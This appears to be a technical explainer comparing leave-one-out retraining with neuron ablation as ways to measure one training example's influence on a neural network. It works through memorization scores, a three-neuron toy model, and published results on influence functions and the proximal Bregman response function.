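# Leave-one-out retraining and neuron ablation as measures of what a single training example does

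## Two ways to measure what one training example did

Leave-one-out retraining and neuron ablation are two ways to measure what a single training example did to a neural network. In leave-one-out (LOO) retraining, a researcher trains the network again on the same data without the example and compares the new network with the original. In neuron ablation, the researcher keeps the trained network and switches off the neurons, or larger parts, that seem to carry the example's influence. Both methods compare the original network with a hypothetical one to which the example contributed nothing. They construct the hypothetical network differently and can give different answers even when the researcher carries out both correctly.

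### A small image classifier

Many of the experiments use classifiers for small pictures, so this section uses one trained on CIFAR-10 to define the basic terms. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each picture belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 pictures for training, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 for testing. A training example is one training picture and its label. The classifier is a neural network that receives a picture as 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels) and computes ten scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score.

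A neural network computes its output through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Its output for a given input is called its activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for pictures, a small set of weights (a filter) slides across the whole image. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high that covers all three colours and so has 75 weights. The filter produces one number at each position on the picture, and the resulting grid of 28 by 28 numbers is a channel. Six filters give six channels, and the next layer takes all six as its input. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues,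 2023) uses "neuron" for a whole channel in a convolutional layer and for a single unit elsewhere. This is convenient because experimenters usually switch a channel on or off as a whole.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that would lower the loss. Each step uses only a random batch of the data. Boston University's course notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Batches and Convolutional Neural Networks* give an example with twelve data points in batches of three, where four steps make one pass through the data,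 called an epoch.

Maini and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with batches of 512, which on CIFAR-10 is roughly 4,900 gradient steps. Each picture contributes directly to only 50 of those steps, each time alongside about 500 others. It also indirectly affects every step after its first use, because those steps start from weights it helped change.

The result also depends on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks. Anyone who compares two networks has to separate the effect of a missing example from random variation between runs.

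### The question, and why people ask it

Suppose the trained classifier labels a new photograph of a bird "airplane". That photograph is the query, the input on which we measure a training example's effect. The example's influence on the query is the difference there would be in the prediction if the example had not contributed. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, including as a change in the loss on the query or in the probability of a correct answer. Influence can be positive or negative, because a training picture may push the prediction towards the right label or away from it.

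Knowing what a single training example did is useful for several reasons. Data scraped from the web and labelled by non-experts contain wrong labels, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents tracing predictions to individual training examples as a way to deal with them. A developer may also want to explain an error. In *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) examined birds that their classifier labelled as airplanes and found influential training pictures of airplanes with a similar shape, layout or colour. Privacy law gives people a right to request the deletion of their data, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining from scratch on the remaining data as the ideal response. Scientists also want to know why networks memorize individual examples. In *What Neural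 Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea that memorizing rare examples helps a network handle rare cases later.

Memorization has an exact meaning in this work. The query may be the training example itself, and the example's influence is then its self-influence: how much its presence in the training data changes the network's prediction for that same example. A high value is what researchers call memorization. Feldman and Zhang define the score for example *i* as

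$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *S* is the training set, *S*∖*i* is the same set without example *i*, *A* is the training procedure, and *h* is the network produced by one run of *A*. *x* is the picture and *y* is its label. The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training, so the score is a property of a training procedure and a dataset rather than of a single trained network.

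*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". Nothing else in the data would lead a network to call that picture a chair. If 98 of 100 networks trained with the example labelled it "chair", and only 2 of 100 trained without it did, the score would be 0.96. For an ordinary cat picture with the right label, the counts might be 99 and 97 and the score 0.02, because thousands of other cat pictures are enough for a network to label it correctly. Feldman and Zhang found that the pictures with high scores were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but atypical ones, so a high score does not prove that a label is wrong.

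An example can also score low because the dataset contains a near-copy, from which the network can still learn much the same thing after the example is removed. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports an average self-influence of 0.495 for text records with near-duplicates and 1.410 for unique records, on a different scale from the one above. Yet the language model reproduced the records with near-duplicates more closely, with an average overlap between its output and the record of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Self-influence therefore measures what an example added to the rest of the data, and is a poor guide to whether the network can reproduce the example's content.

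### Retraining and ablation as procedures

In LOO retraining, a researcher trains a network on the full data, trains again with the same settings but without one example, runs the query through both networks and subtracts one result from the other. Most of the care goes into keeping everything else equal. The second run can begin from fresh random weights (a cold start) or from the finished network's weights (a warm start). Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, note that cold starts are the usual choice and that the two can produce different neural networks. The researcher should also repeat the comparison over many seeds, preferably in pairs of runs that share their random choices. Even then, deleting an example may shift every later example into a different batch. The retraining test in *LoRIF* (2026), which traces language model outputs to training data, avoids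 this by removing the example only from its own batch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven, and leaving later batches unchanged. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, replace the deleted example with an all-black image.

Each deleted example requires at least one new training run, so much of the literature estimates the outcome of retraining instead of observing it. The best-known estimate is the influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics that calculates how the model's weights would change if an example counted slightly more or less in training. Rohit and Laird summarize evidence that in neural networks these estimates do not, in general, correlate strongly with actual retraining results. Because influence functions only approximate retraining, their errors are not evidence about whether retraining itself agrees with ablation.

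Ablation comes from neuroscience, where experimenters deliberately damage brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. In a neural network, the researcher replaces the output of one or more neurons with zero or another fixed value, then runs the query without retraining or otherwise changing the remaining weights. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this to a small network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. It had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. Switching off one neuron in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while switching off another lowered it by 1.4. A third neuron mattered mainly for the digit 1. Switching off another neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a neuron's effect depends a good deal on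 the query.

The two procedures act at different places in a causal chain. Dai and Gifford trace such a chain for image generators, from the source of the data to the training data, the weights, and the generated picture. In a classifier, the example contributes to gradient steps, which change the weights. The weights and the query together determine the activations, which determine the ten scores. Retraining changes the start of this chain and recomputes everything after it. Ablation changes the activations, near the end, and keeps the weights that were trained with the example.

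A hypothetical case shows why it matters where the researcher intervenes. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical pictures of an unusual truck, and the query is another view of the same truck. If a researcher deletes one picture and retrains, the network can still learn the truck from the other, and the prediction may hardly change. In the original run, training on each picture lowered the loss on the other, so the second picture produced smaller gradient steps than it would have alone. If the researcher instead switches off neurons that carry the first picture's contribution, the network has no chance to learn more from the second, and it may get the query wrong. Ablation therefore leaves out compensation, which is what the rest of the network would have learned differently had the example been absent from training.

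Ablating a handful of neurons may also leave some of a picture's influence behind, because a gradient step on one picture usually changes weights in every layer. If the same neurons carry the influence of other pictures too, ablating them removes more than the researcher intended.

### Linking an example to neurons

In leave-one-out retraining, the researcher chooses which example to delete, so the example being measured is known from the start. Ablating neurons does not by itself identify any example. Meyes and colleagues found that one of their neurons served mainly to recognize the digit 1, but that result does not show which of the 60,000 training pictures had given the neuron that role. To measure one example's influence by ablation, a researcher also needs a rule that links the example to particular neurons.

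The choice of rule can matter a lot. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared methods that trace a prediction to training examples with methods that trace it to neurons. To make the two outputs comparable, they took the neurons that mattered for a prediction and retrieved training examples for which similar neurons mattered. These examples overlapped very little with those the example-tracing methods picked for the same predictions. Neither list came from retraining, so the comparison cannot show which was more accurate. It does show that similar neuron use and influence on a prediction are different things, at least as these methods estimate them.

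Experimenters have linked examples to neurons in three ways. Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons after training, by setting channels to zero one after another until the network's prediction for a chosen training example flipped. Kobayashi and colleagues assigned neurons during training. They gave each example its own fixed mask, a list of which neurons are on and which are off, so that the neurons switched off for an example received no direct update from it. Dai and Gifford trained separate components on overlapping portions of the data, and removed an example's influence by dropping every component that trained on it.

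## Theory: the quantity each method defines

A method's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to measure, and an estimate is the number an experiment produces. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, a study of language models, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) first define the estimand, then state the assumptions under which it can be determined from observable data, and only then choose a procedure for estimating it. Retraining and ablation have different estimands.

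### The retraining estimand

For a training example *z* and a query *q*, LOO retraining measures

$$I_{\text{retrain}}(z,q)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[B(q;A(D\setminus z,s))-B(q;A(D,s))\big]$$

*D* is the full training set, *D*∖*z* is *D* without the example *z*, and *A* is the training procedure, meaning everything except the data and the random choices. *A*(*D*, *s*) is the network that training on *D* with seed *s* produces, and 𝔼ₛ is the average over seeds. *B* is the behaviour, a number the researcher computes from a network's output on the query, such as the loss, the probability of the correct label, or 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

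If *B* is the probability of the correct label, a negative result means that the example helped. Feldman and Zhang's memorization score is the same quantity, except that the subtraction is reversed, the query is the example itself, and *B* is either 1 or 0.

Like that score, the formula does not describe any particular network. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from random variation between runs, which no knowledge of the data can remove. They argue that existing methods can therefore predict what would happen if someone trained a new model without the example, but not what the example did to one specific model. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same data always give the same network. The formula then holds for a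 single seed without averaging. Averaging this single-model quantity over many seeds gives the original estimand.

The average effect can also be zero even when the example changes every network's output. Suppose that every network trained with the example gives the query a 50% probability of being a truck, while half the networks trained without it give 100% and the other half 0%. The average is 50% in both cases. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose comparing whole distributions of outputs.

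The estimand also depends on the other examples in *D*. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove an extreme case in which the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and the model learns as much from one member of a group as from the whole group. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out value of every example is exactly zero, even though the dataset as a whole may be indispensable. *Counterfactual memorization*, as *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it, reduces this dependence by also averaging over random subsets of the training data, so that some runs exclude an example's near-copies. This is another estimand, and it can give a different value for the same example.

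### The ablation estimand

Neuron ablation measures

$$I_{\text{ablate}}(z,q)=B(q;\theta_{M(z)\leftarrow c})-B(q;\theta)$$

Here θ is one trained network, such as *A*(*D*, *s*) for a single seed, and *M*(*z*) is the set of neurons that the researcher links to the example. The arrow means that the researcher replaces the outputs of those neurons with the value *c* and leaves the rest of the network alone. *B* and *q* are the same as before.

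The example enters this formula only through *M*(*z*), and the training set and training procedure do not appear in it. The researcher chooses both *M*(*z*) and *c*. Two researchers studying the same network, example and query could therefore pick different neurons or replacement values and get different answers without either making a mistake. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions involved in ablating part of a language model, including how finely to divide the model, which type of component to ablate, what value to put in its place and which set of components to remove.

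Retraining also involves choices, but whoever trained the network has already made most of them, including the learning rate and the dataset. Ordinary training does not define *M*(*z*), but a developer can define it during training by assigning neurons to examples, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with their masks.

"Leave-one-out" can also refer to ablation. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses the term for a method that ablates one component of a network at a time and records the change in output, with no retraining. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies both leave-one-out retraining and component ablation as perturbation, meaning that the researcher removes something and observes the output, though retraining changes the training data and ablation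 changes the trained network.

### A model with three neurons

A very small model shows how far apart the two quantities can be. It has three neurons with activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and its output is the score

$$f(h)=w\cdot h=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+w_3h_3$$

Only the three weights *w* are learned. The model assigns an input to class 1 if the score is above 0.25, and to class 0 otherwise. The three training examples, written as the activations they produce, are *a* = (1, 0, 0), a copy *a*′ = (1, 0, 0), and *b* = (0, 1, 1). All three have a target score of 1.

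To fit *a* and *a*′ exactly, *w*₁ must be 1. To fit *b*, *w*₂ and *w*₃ must add up to 1, which many pairs do, such as 1 and 0 or 0.3 and 0.7. Minimum-norm least squares picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is *w* = (1, 0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches the same solution. Nothing in this procedure is random, so there is no need to average over seeds.

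The two methods give different values for the influence of *a* on the model's score for *a*. If a researcher deletes *a* and fits the model again, the copy *a*′ still requires *w*₁ to be 1, so the weights do not change, *f*(*a*) stays at 1, and the retraining influence is 0. Ablation instead keeps the fitted model and sets neuron 1, the only neuron that responds to *a*, to zero. The score *f*(*a*) then falls from 1 to 0 and the class changes, so the ablation influence is −1.

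Without *b*, nothing in the data requires *w*₂ or *w*₃ to differ from zero, so retraining gives *w* = (1, 0, 0). The score *f*(*b*) falls from 1 to 0 and the class changes. Setting neuron 2 to zero in the original model lowers *f*(*b*) only to 0.5, because neuron 3 still contributes 0.5. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the class stays the same, and a researcher who looked only at the class would conclude that neuron 2 did not matter. Setting neurons 2 and 3 to zero together lowers *f*(*b*) to 0, as retraining does.

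Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. Two causes are each sufficient for an effect, so removing either one changes nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and warns that experiments which ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. The three-neuron model has one such pair among its training examples and, if *B* is the class, another among its neurons. Retraining without *a* or *a*′ alone misses its effect because the other example is still present, and ablating neuron 2 or 3 alone fails for the same reason. If *B* is the score, however, ablating neuron 2 has a visible effect. Mueller expects this to be the more common case in neural networks, where the contributions of several components usually add up.

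If the researcher deletes both members of a pair, *a* and *a*′, the refitted weights are (0, 0.5, 0.5) and *f*(*a*) is 0, the same as when neuron 1 is off. Ablating neuron 1 therefore matches a retraining experiment that removes two examples rather than one.

### When the two quantities agree

It is possible to account for the whole gap between the two methods in this model. Gradient descent builds each weight out of small steps, and each step is a sum of contributions from the training examples. Let *u*ᵢⱼ be the total amount that example *i* adds to weight *j* over the whole run. The examples *a* and *a*′ always have the same error, so they push *w*₁ equally hard, and each contributes 0.5. Example *b* contributes 0.5 to *w*₂ and 0.5 to *w*₃. Let *u*′ᵢⱼ be the corresponding amounts in a run without *z*, and let *q*ⱼ be the activation of neuron *j* on the query. The score after ablation minus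 the score after retraining is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\notin M}u_{zj}\,q_j}_{\text{left over}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_{j\in M}\sum_{i\neq z}u_{ij}\,q_j}_{\text{collateral}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_{j}\sum_{i\neq z}(u'_{ij}-u_{ij})\,q_j}_{\text{compensation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j\in M}w_j\,c_j}_{\text{replacement}}$$

Each term corresponds to one condition for agreement.

The leftover term is what *z* contributed to the neurons that were not ablated. It is zero under **isolation**, the property that these neurons carry no influence from *z*.

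The collateral term is what other examples contributed to the ablated neurons. It is zero if ablation leaves the influence of all other examples unchanged, a property called **selectivity**.

The compensation term is how much more the other examples would have contributed if *z* had not been in the training set. No choice of neurons to ablate can make this term zero, because it depends on how training would have gone without *z*.

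The replacement term is what the value *c* itself feeds into the rest of the model. It is zero here whenever *c* is zero.

The table applies this to the example, using the removed example itself as the query in every row. The last two rows replace each neuron's output with its average over the three training examples. That average is 2/3 for neuron 1 and 1/3 for neurons 2 and 3.

| Example | Neurons ablated | Replacement value | Score after retraining | Score after ablation | Same class? | Condition that fails |
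|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | selectivity; no compensation |
| *b* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no | isolation |
| *b* | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | none |
| *b* | 2 and 3 | average | 0 | 0.33 | no | harmless replacement |
| *a* | 1 | average | 1 | 0.67 | yes | selectivity; no compensation; harmless replacement |

In the first row, the gap of 1 comes from two failures of 0.5 each. Ablating neuron 1 removes the 0.5 that came from *a*′ as well as the 0.5 that came from *a*. A perfectly selective method would remove only the contribution of *a*, but it would still leave *f*(*a*) at 0.5, while retraining gives 1 because *a*′ would have contributed the missing half. Whether there is compensation "that matters" depends on the behaviour *B* under study. Compensation matters if *B* is the score but not if *B* is the class, since 0.5 and 1 are both above 0.25. The disagreement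 about the class is entirely due to poor selectivity.

The fourth row ablates the right neurons but replaces their activations with the wrong value. Holding neurons 2 and 3 at their averages gives the model a weak signal that something like *b* is present, which is enough to keep the input in class 1. It also raises the score for *a* from 1 to 1.33, although retraining without *b* would not change that score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing an activation can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion resembles the absence of an example. Replacing activations with zero is harmless in the three-neuron model because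 the rest of the model only adds up the neurons' outputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral in a deep network, and researchers have tried several alternatives.

In the last row, three conditions fail, but ablation and retraining still give the same class because the replacement value happens to restore most of what the ablation took away. The four conditions together are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Because errors can cancel, agreement on the predicted class is weak evidence that an ablation removed the right thing. Agreement on scores across many queries, including unrelated ones, is much better evidence.

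The exact sum holds only because this model is linear and starts from zero. In a deep network, the weights are still the sum of the random starting weights and each example's contribution, but the output is no longer a simple sum of those contributions. A looser version of the argument for sufficiency still holds. If the other examples would have made the same contributions without *z*, then retraining removes only the contribution of *z*. If *M*(*z*) carries all of that contribution and nothing else, and *c* adds nothing, then ablation removes the same thing.

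Isolation and selectivity also conflict. Adding neurons to *M*(*z*) captures more of the example's influence, but also more of the other examples' influence. In an ordinary network, there may be no set of neurons that even roughly satisfies both conditions. Designs that separate examples during training try to create one. Dai and Gifford achieve isolation by dropping every component that trained on the example. Their theorem about the other examples is weaker than selectivity as defined here. It guarantees that each of them keeps at least one component that trained on it, so its influence does not vanish, but the size of that influence may change.

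Compensation remains even when separation is ideal. Li and Janson require an ablation to hold all other parts of the model fixed, because the purpose is to interpret that model.

### Different questions and inaccurate answers

Two influence measures can disagree because they are meant to estimate different quantities, or because one of them estimates the same quantity badly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call the first problem specification mismatch and the second approximation error, and argue that researchers have often blamed approximation error for disagreements that come from mismatch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also treats separating the target from its approximation as a major lesson of recent work.

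Li and colleagues define an influence measure by three components. The behaviour *B* is the number whose change the researcher wants to explain. The intervention *P* is what happens to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight. The counterfactual training process *T* produces a hypothetical model from that intervention, for example by retraining from scratch or by taking a single gradient step from the finished model. The influence is the expected difference in *B* between the hypothetical model and the real one. Measures that differ in any component define different quantities, so their values may differ even if every calculation is exact.

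To test this, the researchers chose multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, because exact calculation is feasible for it. They added a small penalty on large weights. The resulting model has exactly one best solution, so differences between random runs cannot affect the comparison. Each run used 20,000 training pictures and 1,000 queries from FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, and ranked 1,000 candidate training pictures by their influence on each query. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

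| Ingredient changed | Measures compared | τ on FashionMNIST | τ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | loss and score of the correct class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | removal and slight upweighting (0.001) | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | removal and stronger upweighting (0.1) | 0.771 | 0.060 |
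| Training process | one gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | one gradient step and full re-optimization | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The hard margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin compares the correct class's score with all the other scores combined, and it ranks examples exactly as the loss does because each is a monotonic function of the other. The raw score of the correct class leaves out the other classes, and using it changes the ranking a great deal. A comparison of retraining with ablation must therefore use the same *B* for both, or it will find disagreement that neither method causes.

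The last row is the most relevant to ablation. A single gradient step on an example shows how that example changes the finished model when every other example is left out of the calculation. Re-optimization includes the other examples, whose gradients counteract the change until the model's parameters settle. Li and colleagues calculate this response for a very small change in the example's weight. The two rankings are almost unrelated. Neither measure is an ablation, so this result doesn't show how far ablation will differ from retraining. It does show that the response of the other examples, which is the source of compensation, can dominate a ranking even in a one-layer model.

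Li and colleagues also measured approximation error by holding all three ingredients fixed and comparing the exact value with linear approximations, which extend the slope at the real model in a straight line. The approximations' rankings got worse as the hypothetical model moved further from the real one, except where the behaviour was itself linear in the weights. Approximation error should grow with distance in this way, whereas a change of question produces disagreement immediately.

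The CIFAR-10 results come from a supplementary check with 10,000 training pictures, 500 queries and 500 candidates. It used a small convolutional network, which has no single best solution. The effects of behaviour and training process are much the same as before, but the comparison between removal and upweighting is harder to interpret. Its rank correlations are close to zero even for slight upweighting, and the two measures gave an example's influence the same sign for only 5% to 11% of candidates, far below the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues call this version of leave-one-out "local", which suggests that they re-optimized from the finished network instead of retraining from scratch.

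A likely explanation is that the network had not finished training. Further training would then shift its behaviour on most queries in the same direction, whichever example the researchers removed or upweighted. Comparing removal with upweighting requires reversing the sign of one measure, which would turn this shared shift into near-total disagreement. If so, these two rows reflect incomplete training more than a deep difference between removing an example and reweighting it. The FashionMNIST figures are cleaner evidence.

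Li and colleagues classify five families of methods: feature similarity, gradient similarity, methods that follow the training trajectory, influence functions, and leave-one-out retraining. Ablation is not among them, but their definition can include it. Setting a neuron's output to zero has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that connect it to later neurons, so an ablated network is the same network with different weights, and one can subtract its behaviour from that of the original. The behaviour *B* carries over to ablation unchanged. The intervention acts on neurons and depends on the example only through *M*(*z*), and the training process is empty because no training follows.

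On this reading, retraining and ablation differ in two of the three ingredients, and a disagreement between perfect versions of them is a specification mismatch. The search for neurons can still introduce approximation error, depending on how the researcher defines *M*(*z*). If *M*(*z*) is whatever a certain search procedure returns, the ablation is exact by definition. If *M*(*z*) is meant to be the set of neurons that carry the example's influence, the search may miss some of them, as in the second row of the three-neuron table, and the ablation then estimates the researcher's target poorly.

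### The case for each estimand

Leave-one-out retraining shows what the training procedure would have produced without the example, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to collect, buy, correct or delete data. It requires no theory about where a network stores anything, and it includes any resulting change in what the model learns from the remaining examples. In the three-neuron dataset, for instance, it correctly shows that deleting *a* would not change the model.

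The same zero is unsatisfying as a measure of credit, because *a* and *a*′ each receive an influence of zero on the score for *a*, although that score comes entirely from these two examples. *Data Shapley* (2019) objects to leave-one-out as unfair and proposes averaging an example's contribution over all the subsets of data it could be added to. In the three-neuron model this gives *a* and *a*′ 0.5 each and *b* nothing, which matches their actual contributions to *w*₁. The objection shows that the effect of a deletion is not always a good measure of credit, but not that leave-one-out measures that effect wrongly.

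Ablation measures how much a particular model's behaviour on a query depends on a chosen set of neurons. A developer who must explain or repair a deployed network cares about that network, not the average of the networks that other seeds would have produced. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) consider the common case where someone has a published model and its training data but cannot repeat the training. They argue that, because one cannot go back and find out what an example contributed, one has to measure sensitivity instead, meaning how strongly the given model responds to the example.

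Ablation also works on a single published model. However, its formula gives a precise number for any set of neurons, including a random one, so the result can't show whether the neurons were correctly linked to the example.

Wei and colleagues propose to train the finished model a little longer, once with the full data and once without the example, and to compare the two results. This is a third estimand, separate from ablation and retraining from scratch, and it gives a third set of values in the three-neuron model. The fitted model has no error on any example, so further training without *b* produces no gradient and *f*(*b*) stays at 1. The influence of *b* on its own score is then 0, whereas retraining from scratch and ablating neurons 2 and 3 both give −1. Warm and cold starts can also differ because a model does not necessarily lose what it learned from an example when later training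 leaves that example out.

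## Experiments that retrain without the example

### Matching the two runs

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) define leave-one-out influence by comparing two runs with the same settings and starting weights, so that only the example differs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) left the example in its batch and multiplied its loss by zero, so that the example produced no gradient and every other example kept its place.

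Replacing the example with a blank, as Dai and Gifford did with a black image, also preserves the batches. But the second network then learns something from the blank that a network trained on one fewer example would not. Zero weighting avoids this, though not perfectly in networks with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations by their average and spread within the batch. In these networks, the zero-weighted picture still affects how the other pictures in its batch are processed.

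Even a perfectly matched pair of runs gives a result for only one seed, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls a trajectory-specific score. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one example's average influence over seeds with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many. Feldman and Zhang calculated that getting the standard deviation below 0.1 for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of runs.

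### Early agreement on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced influence functions to modern machine learning and checked them against real retraining. Their formula predicts how much the loss on a query *q* will change if a researcher removes the training example *z*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

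Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss at the trained weights, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The two gradients alone would show whether a training step on *z* also helps *q*. The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the data, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of *z*. Removing *z* will not move the weights far in directions that would sharply raise the loss on other examples. The formula therefore accounts for compensation by the other examples, at least for small changes around the finished model.

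Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST. They chose a test digit that the model had misclassified and picked the 500 training pictures with the largest predicted influence on it. They then retrained the model without each picture in turn, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. As in Li and colleagues' logistic regression, there was a single best solution, so the choice of random seed added no noise that could hide the effect.

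They also tested a convolutional network on the 100 most influential pictures and again reported that the predicted effects matched the measured ones. But they retrained the network for 30,000 steps from its finished weights, so the test did not show what a network trained from scratch without the picture would do. Both tests used the pictures with the largest predicted effects, and large effects are the easiest to detect.

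### Bae and colleagues: a different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained each model once on the full data and then 20 more times from the same starting weights, leaving out a different randomly chosen example each time. The correlation between the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions and the actual changes was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

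To find out why, they went from retraining to the influence function in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs. The first step starts retraining from the finished weights instead of the original random ones. The second adds a penalty for moving far from the finished weights, because practical calculations add a small constant to the Hessian that has this effect. The third removes the effect of further training on an unfinished network by replacing the training objective with one for which the current weights are optimal. The fourth uses a linear approximation, and the fifth solves the resulting equations inexactly.

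Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" and the last two "errors", because only the last two are mistakes in answering a fixed question. The gaps accounted for most of the disagreement in every kind of task they tried, from tables of numbers to language modelling. In most of the neural networks they tested, the errors were at least ten times smaller.

After the third step, the target is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimizes

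$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}L\big(f(\theta,x),t\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, θₛ is the finished weights, θ is the new weights, and *f* is the network's output. In the first term, *D* is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on each training example has moved from the finished network's output. For the usual classification loss, minimizing this term amounts to training on the finished network's predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The second term rewards a high loss on the example to be removed, which has input *x* and label *t*. The third term keeps the new weights close to the finished ones, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

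With the PBRF as the target, the correlation for the multilayer perceptron rose from 0.032 to 0.974. The influence function therefore closely approximated the PBRF, but not the effect of retraining. Retraining produces a network that never saw the example, whereas the PBRF starts from a network that has learned the example and raises its loss on it while holding its other predictions in place. A commenter on the blog post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* noted that learning to do well on an example and later learning to do badly on it differs from never learning anything directly about it.

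The three-neuron model shows how much the PBRF can differ from retraining. The model fits every example perfectly, so with squared error the two terms for the removed example cancel, and the finished weights already minimize the rest. The PBRF therefore leaves the model unchanged whichever example the researcher removes, whereas retraining without *b* lowers its score from 1 to 0. In one respect the PBRF is more like ablation than retraining, because it also starts from the finished network and leaves out what the network would have learned from the other examples if the removed one had been absent. Unlike ablation, it can change any weight in the network.

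Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the correlation between the influence function's predictions and three targets.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
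| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

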